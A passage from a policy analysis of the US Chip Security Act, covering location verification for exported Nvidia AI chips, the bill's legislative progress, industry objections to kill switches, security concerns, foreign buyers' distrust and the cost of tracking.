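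The original bill set a deadline of 180 days. If the president signs the act at the end of 2026 with the deadline in the March text, the Commerce Department will have until the end of 2027, and Nvidia will probably ship several million more chips in the meantime. The March text also calls for techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, and companies could use that wording to resist better methods developed later.

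Industry and lawmakers disagree about what is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But Nvidia now requires some customers to use location software, so it can hardly argue that estimating a chip's location is impossible, though doing so reliably is harder when the owner is trying to cheat.

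The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By July, Senate leaders planned to attach it to the annual defence bill along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH acts, according to Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). All three were part of the December negotiations, and none is law yet. The Chip Security Act's final text may differ from the March version.

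BIS can require location checks without waiting for Congress because, as CNAS pointed out in 2025, it can already make them a condition of a licence. That power covered few sales in Southeast Asia at the time, but the November 2026 rule extended it to most buyers in the region's main data-centre markets. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, argues that location verification would let BIS approve more exports, since officials now must choose between broad restrictions and the risk of diversion. For an honest data-centre operator in Johor, proving each month where its chips are would probably be less trouble than waiting for officials to study every order.

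### Objections to tracking

Reporting a chip's location is different from disabling the chip, though much of the public argument confuses the two. In a location check, the chip responds to a query and keeps working, whatever the result. Disabling it would require either a way to send it a stop command or a chip that shuts down when a permit expires. The main clause of the March bill requires only that officials can verify whether someone has diverted a chip.

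Nvidia's best-known objection is to chips that can be disabled remotely. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's data centre, and so could a government in a trade dispute.

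The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* goes further and argues that location checks alone would make chips less secure. Any added code can contain mistakes, and a program that runs on thousands of servers and communicates with outside computers is an attractive target. The risk depends a lot on the design. A chip that only signs random numbers with a key it already has gives an attacker little to exploit, but a program that reads detailed data from the server and accepts remote updates gives an attacker much more. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, at least lets customers look for flaws.

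Chinese officials distrust both functions. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Compulsory checks would give Beijing another reason to keep out licensed chips like the H200, although it has already blocked most of those. The distrust would help the United States with smuggled chips, since buyers who fear exposure may pay less or not buy at all.

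Buyers in other countries are a bigger worry. A company in Indonesia may accept location checks but suspect that Washington will add an off switch later. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware (built-in software) that Nvidia has signed, so customers already have to trust the company. A law that explicitly ruled out remote disabling would reassure them somewhat. For now, few of them have a good alternative, because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

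The cost looks small. If a verifier ran 50 landmarks at $200,000 a year each, the total would be $10 million a year, or less than $2 for each chip Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026, at a price of about $40,000 per chip. Following up on chips that do not respond would cost more, particularly if honest customers often had connection problems.

The checks would be least effective on chips already sold. Nvidia could probably add location verification to H100s and later chips through software, because those chips already have signing keys. But owners would have to install the software, and smugglers and their customers would not do so. Under the March text, a chip already in a foreign data centre would come under the act only when somebody reexported it or transferred it to another user. Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would therefore stay untracked for the rest of their useful lives,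 which for most will end around 2030.
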